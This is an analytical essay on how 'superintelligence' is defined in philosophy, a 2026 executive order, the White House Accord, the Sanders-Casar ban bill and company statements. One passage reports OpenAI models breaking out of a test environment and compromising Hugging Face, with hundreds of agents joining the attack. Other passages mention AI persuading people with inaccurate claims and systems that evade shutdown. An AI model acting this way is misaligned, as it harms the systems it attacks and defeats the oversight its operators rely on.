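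The results show that AI systems can influence people, but not what goals those systems have. The researchers told the models to persuade, and the debaters chose the policy positions the models defended. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, but that rating describes how the AI came across to them. A fraudster could use similar instructions to direct donations to a different bank account, if the model complied.

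The AI's advantage in the experiments seems to have come mainly from giving people more information, and the results don't show that it understood their perspectives unusually well. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly seemed unable to tell them apart. A system can therefore be very good at changing minds without caring about people, understanding them deeply or telling them the truth.

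### Persuasive definitions

In a 1938 article, the philosopher C. L. Stevenson described persuasive definitions, which change what a word describes while keeping the feelings attached to it, so that people come to admire or condemn something different. For example, if people call someone cultured because he is widely read, a critic might say that true culture is imaginative sensitivity. People who accept that definition have a reason to admire poets more and professors less, although they have learned nothing new about either.

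Including benevolence in the definition of superintelligence changes which machines the word covers, but not what they can do. Suppose two machines have identical abilities, but one is benevolent and the other is willing to starve a city to win a game. Under this definition, only the first is superintelligent, though the second is just as powerful. People who worried about superintelligence would still have to worry about machines like the second, and would need a new word for them.

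If the definition of superintelligence includes safety, "superintelligence is safe" is true by definition, but we would still have to find out whether any particular system is safe. Similarly, if we called only things that heal "medicine", a pharmacist would still have to check whether the pills in a bottle were poison. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, describes an unspoken assumption that better performance brings better morality. A definition that combines performance and morality could make this assumption harder to notice.

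It is a mistake to take reassurance from Pearce's definition and apply it to machines that don't meet it. Pearce himself makes this mistake less than his definition might suggest. He says that any definition of intelligence is stipulative, meaning that it lays down how to use a word instead of reporting a fact, and he warns that a machine without feelings could turn the world's matter into suffering. A reply under his essay adds that such a machine could take over the world, and says that Pearce's argument is no reason to dismiss that worry. Petersen avoids the mistake because he claims that superintelligence in the usual sense might become ethical, a claim that could turn out to be false.

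An evaluative definition, one that includes a judgement about what is good, can still guide developers. A laboratory that aims for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense succeeds when its machine greatly outperforms people, even if the machine then kills them. If the definition also requires benevolence, the laboratory hasn't finished until the machine's goals are benevolent too. The choice of definition could therefore affect what the laboratory measures, whom it hires and when it stops. Some companies now include human benefit in their descriptions of superintelligence.

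This is a good defence of the goal, but the word "superintelligence" doesn't need to include it. "Benevolent superintelligence" sets the same goal and leaves "superintelligence" as a name for a machine that isn't benevolent. It also makes it clearer that someone has to check both the machine's abilities and its benevolence. A company that has spent billions on a machine will be tempted to count its abilities as evidence that it is good, especially if one word covers both. People would still disagree about the goal, since benevolence as Pearce understands it might mean replacing humanity with something happier.

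### Two ways to set the threshold wrong

If a definition used for warnings sets its threshold too high, the warning comes late. For example, a system might become able in March to cause a catastrophe but not meet the official definition of superintelligence until November. A government that waited until then to act would lose eight months. If the threshold is too low, the warning applies to too many systems. A rule that counted any program better than a person at one task would include pocket calculators, and officials would soon stop paying attention.

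For example, suppose companies release 1,000 systems and ten of them are dangerous.

| Threshold | Systems flagged | Dangerous systems missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 0 | 490 |
| High | 4 | 6 | 0 |

With the low threshold, 98% of warnings are wrong. It catches six more dangerous systems than the high threshold but raises 490 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing a dangerous system does more than about 82 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is easy to believe if the harm is a catastrophe and the false alarm is a week of tests. But this holds only if officials examine all 500 systems carefully. If they had time for only 50 and chose them at random, they would find one dangerous system on average, fewer than the four that the high threshold catches.

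If a warning is issued whenever a system meets the definition of superintelligence, requiring breadth, integration or good judgement as well as ability can't increase the number of warnings and may reduce it. Benevolence is the worst requirement to add, because it excludes exactly the systems that the warnings are for. A hostile system would still not count even if the required level of ability were lowered.

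Even for a single ability such as persuasion, whether an AI passes depends heavily on the threshold. Current AI passes if it has to beat random members of the public, and in text conversations it also passes if it has to beat elite debaters. It would fail a test that required large changes of opinion lasting most of a year. But a foreign government trying to influence an election next week might not need the changes to last that long.

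Müller and Cannon, who reject the standard argument for existential risk, still think that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage through bad design or misuse. This is a reason to take some precautions before superintelligence arrives, particularly when a system can be dangerous in one domain long before it is broadly capable. Regulators could use a low threshold to require cheap tests and a higher one to restrict release. They could set each threshold according to what a system can do and how burdensome the required action is, whether or not anyone calls the system superintelligent.

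## What governments and companies call superintelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It requires United States federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official documents where they would have written "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI".

### A new federal name for AI

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the order in full. Section 3(a) gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* describes that definition as covering any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people define. The definition doesn't require a system to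 reach a set level of performance, outperform any particular group or handle a range of tasks, so it covers a program that sorts photographs badly as well as one that outperforms everyone at everything.

Section 1 of the order makes a more ambitious claim, that today's systems empower Americans to do what was previously impossible in science, medicine and nearly every other field. This describes what people can do with a tool, and would also apply to a tool like the telescope, which made previously impossible things possible. Bostrom's definition seems similarly broad, but it requires the system itself to outperform people.

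The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects those capabilities. As of early December, the White House doesn't appear to have published one. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the statute.

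The proposal could matter much more than the renaming. According to Arnold & Porter, the order changes no statute, places no duties on private companies and sets no penalties, but a new statutory definition could change which products existing laws cover. Suppose a law requires agencies to disclose any artificial intelligence they use to decide who gets benefits. If Congress narrowed the definition to systems that achieve what was previously impossible, an agency might no longer have to disclose a simple program that wrongly cuts people off.

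Agencies have started to change their language. The National Institute of Standards and Technology posted a notice that it is updating its communications. NASA's explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024) dates from more than two years before the order and now cites it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Trump created the group on 4 October and that it also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary. The group's name doesn't show whether it deals with all AI or only with machines that might outperform everyone.

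Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Trump explaining the change by saying that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". The Hindustan Times article adds that the new name is meant to improve public opinion of the technology, and cites a poll in which 71% of people wanted stricter guardrails. The order works as a persuasive definition because it applies an impressive word to ordinary software.

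Private companies may also come under pressure to use the term. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports Trump's claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, will soon make it mandatory. Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately gave details. A binding rule would probably need a cost-benefit analysis and could face a free-speech challenge in court, though the SEC has some authority to define terms and treat similar ones as misleading if they might confuse investors. The required term would itself be confusing, because companies would have to apply it to products as simple as spam filters.

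### The White House Accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The one-page agreement is voluntary, and its commitments are meant for "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". The commitments do not depend on the term "superintelligence" and would be the same if the title said "AI" instead.

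They promised four layers of oversight. Internal controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and stop models from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee makes sure any problems get fixed.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. The audits also assess whether controls are "operating as intended", which depends on what the company intended. If one company designs its controls to stop 99% of attempted cyberattacks and another designs them to stop 80%, both could pass, although the second lets through 20 times as many.

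The Accord could still have financial and legal effects. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a passage that allows the steps to become laws or regulations later. Arnold & Porter add that customers could write them into contracts, insurers could expect them, and courts could treat them as the normal standard of care. A contract that copies the commitments would also need the phrase "frontier models" to limit their scope. The executive order defines "Super Intelligence" broadly enough to include spam filters, so a contract that used that definition instead would require a board committee to oversee them.

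### Bans on superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together, and the second would be a much higher standard.

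A draft bill from Sen. Sanders's office (2026) quotes "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" as the conditions for lifting the prohibition. Because people need to know what a criminal law forbids, it has to be much more exact than a public appeal, which can leave open how many scientists make a consensus and who counts them.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in Congress later that month. Their one-page summary defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The wording that Common Dreams quoted on 23 September requires the system to exceed human performance across most domains.

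This change raises the threshold considerably, because the summary's wording describes roughly AGI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, Astra may have met the summary's definition of a banned system on its release day. The later wording still doesn't specify which humans a system must exceed. Today's models might exceed a median adult in most domains, but no system comes close to exceeding a large organised group in most of them. This choice matters because people could face up to 20 years in prison.

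Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. A machine whose only ability was designing a catastrophic virus might therefore count as superintelligent. It would be far too narrow to meet Bostrom's definition, but there is good reason to include it in a law meant to prevent catastrophe.

According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, the bill also lists warning signs and would ban systems that can evade shutdown commands, carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, help people design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or improve themselves recursively. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on recursive self-improvement.

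The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but Democrats won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress begins in January. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, so the sponsors would need some Republican votes even if every Democrat supported the bill.

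If the bill passed, agencies following the executive order might have to explain on their websites that the new law criminalizes "artificial superintelligence" but not what the order calls "super intelligence".

### Why laws count computing power

The bill's temporary pause uses a different test from its permanent ban. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause in the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (simple calculations such as additions). The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year.

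This number is attractive to lawmakers because developers know it before they start. Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until someone has trained and tested it, but a common formula estimates the computation in advance:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, so it falls under the pause. Inspectors can also check the figure against the hardware. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, takes about 29 days to reach the threshold, and that many chips and the electricity they use are hard to hide.

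The March draft from Sanders's office proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres, which it defined by their buildings, equipment and server racks. An inspector can find a building without knowing anything about machine learning, but would learn very little from it about what the models inside can do.

A computation threshold measures a possible cause of superintelligence, not ability itself, so it can be wrong in both directions. It would include an enormous weather model that can't hold a conversation and miss a smaller model trained with better methods. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years they could match today's models trained with 10²⁵ operations using only an eighth as much computation. The department could account for this in its yearly adjustment if it lowered the threshold quickly enough.

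The limit on training operations is a poor guide to adaptation, because a model can become more capable after training ends. Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, and the smaller model in Agno's test scored higher with another model's notes. Neither change added any training operations.

Connecting separate models causes a similar problem. Suppose a company trains ten specialist models, using 5 × 10²⁴ operations for each, and connects them so that they check one another's work. Each model is below the threshold, but their combined training used five times that amount. The pause applies only if the law treats them as one system.

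Groups are even harder to cover. A company can make 1,000 copies of the 100-billion-parameter model without any further training. Running the model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. If every copy wrote 100 tokens a second for a year, together they would use about 6 × 10²³ operations, only 6% of the threshold. Even a law that counted this computation along with the training would not cover them.

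A list of dangerous capabilities works better in these cases, because evaluators can test the whole group with its tools and memory. But they can test only for dangers that someone thought to list. They also need the finished system, which may already have done harm during training or testing. It makes sense to use computation to choose which projects inspectors examine early, and capability tests to decide what happens to the resulting systems.

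The pause could also prevent useful repairs. As The Standard describes it, companies could not modify or fine-tune covered systems until the department had its staff and rules in place. If a released model turned out to help people make poisons, its developer might have to withdraw it because retraining it to refuse would be illegal.

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft federal bill from Rep. Obernolte's office, defines artificial intelligence partly as a system that "can learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to datasets", but it doesn't specify how quickly the system must learn. A filter that takes a year to recognise a new kind of spam meets that part of the definition as fully as a model that masters a new game in an hour.

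### Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI

Companies use "superintelligence" for products and research aims, and they often combine what a system can do with whom it should serve. Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's version, "personal superintelligence", in a July 2025 letter. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described "humanist superintelligence" that November. OpenAI's usage in its posts of May 2023 and November 2025 is closer to the standard one.

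| Company | What the system can do | Whom it is for | Promised limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Know a person well and help them reach their goals; no threshold | Each user | Work to reduce safety risks, and care over which models to release openly |
| Microsoft | Perform at a very advanced level, mostly in particular fields | People and humanity in general | Restricted autonomy, with people in control |
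| OpenAI | Far more than AGI, with better than expert skill in most domains | Humanity as a whole | No one should deploy it without being able to align and control it |

In Meta's phrase "personal superintelligence", "personal" mainly refers to who controls the system. Zuckerberg contrasts his plan with a central system that automates all valuable work and leaves people to live on what it produces. Spreading control among users may prevent one company or government from having all the power, but it doesn't settle what happens when users want different things. For example, a landlord's assistant could look for ways to raise the rent while the tenant's looks for ways to avoid paying it, and the two people could end up in a long court case even if each assistant served its user perfectly.

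Microsoft's definition is the furthest from Bostrom's because Suleyman wants systems that tend to be specialised, such as a medical superintelligence. A program that diagnosed illnesses far better than any doctor could qualify even if it were useless at law and engineering. The definition also includes the limits Microsoft promises, so a system that escaped human control would no longer be a "humanist" superintelligence. Including the limits in the definition is not evidence that they will hold.

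OpenAI separates ability from safety more clearly. Its 2023 post describes possible systems that would exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. OpenAI later warned that such a system should be used only if it can be aligned and controlled, but a system that failed this condition would still be superintelligent.

The strength of a company's language doesn't show what it has agreed to do. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord. Microsoft may have had other reasons for not signing and could adopt the same controls anyway, but Suleyman's phrase doesn't commit the company to an outside audit.

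### A spam filter, Astra and a thousand agents

The same three cases make these texts easier to compare. The first is the spam filter, which learned from messages that users had marked as junk. The second is GPT-6 Astra. The third is a group of 1,000 coordinated agents that all run the 100-billion-parameter model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Text | Spam filter | GPT-6 Astra | 1,000 agents |
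|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14434 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commitments in the Accord | No | Yes | If their model counts as frontier |
| October 2025 statement | No | No | Only if they far outperform people together |
| Ban, early summary | No | Yes, if it is an AGI | If they match people together |
| Ban, later wording | No | Disputed | If they exceed people together |
| Pause at 10²⁵ operations | No | Almost certainly | No |
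| Meta | No | Partly | Only if they serve one user |
| Microsoft | No | No, too general | No, if they act with little control |
| OpenAI | No | No | Only if they beat experts in most domains |

The order is the only text whose definition of super intelligence covers the spam filter, because the filter predicts whether a message is junk and that prediction changes what appears in someone's inbox. Anyone who reads in a federal report that 5,000 offices use super intelligence will therefore learn almost nothing about how capable the software is.

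The texts differ most on Astra. It almost certainly exceeds the computing threshold, since Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had already used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by 2023. OpenAI's own standard excludes it, because that standard requires a system far beyond AGI and Astra might only just qualify as AGI. The Sanders and Casar bill's list of warning signs could ban Astra regardless of its breadth, because OpenAI has placed it at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A ban would depend on whether the bill's test applied to the full model or the restricted public version.

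AI agents have already acted as a group in a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly separate agents had joined the attack. Sanders's office used this and similar incidents to argue for the ban, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

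The Accord's promise to stop models from breaking into other systems directly addresses this kind of attack, though auditors would have to test agents together. The bill's summary refers in one place to plural "AI systems" that could disempower humanity, which may allow a court to consider a group's combined abilities. It is less clear who would be responsible, since the developer might have trained a legal model and a customer might have connected a thousand copies of it. The bill bans deployment as well as development, so the customer could go to prison rather than the developer.

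### Whether the word serves power

The digital humanities scholar James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (December 2025) that talk of superintelligence serves the people who already control AI. Predictions of an all-powerful machine make its arrival seem inevitable and its builders uniquely qualified to manage it. Meanwhile, governments and the public pay less attention to what AI already does, such as watching workers and helping to decide who gets a job or a loan.

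Trump renamed AI, a technology that many voters distrust, "super intelligence", and at the signing of the Accord he said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". If only the winner of a race matters, any rule that slows a company down can seem to help China. The Accord lets each company choose its own auditor and gives the public no vote on what the auditor should look for.

But the same word can also be used against the companies. Sanders and Casar use it to justify closing firms down and destroying their most advanced systems. Some employees of AI companies support them, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). These employees could lose their jobs under the ban, so their warnings are hard to explain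 as a way to gain power for their employers, though they could still be wrong about the danger.

A word can be politically useful and still name a real possibility. In 2003, the American and British governments used the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" to justify invading Iraq. Iraq turned out not to have the stockpiles they described, but the phrase also covers nuclear bombs, which do exist. Researchers have to study machines to find out whether superintelligence is possible. They can't settle the question by examining the motives of people who talk about it.

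O'Sullivan's argument is stronger as a claim about attention and authority. Even if superintelligence is possible, companies could exaggerate how close it is, or use it to avoid questions about a hiring program that rejects disabled applicants today. A legislature can investigate both superintelligence and the hiring program, but that would be harder if it had to call them both superintelligence.
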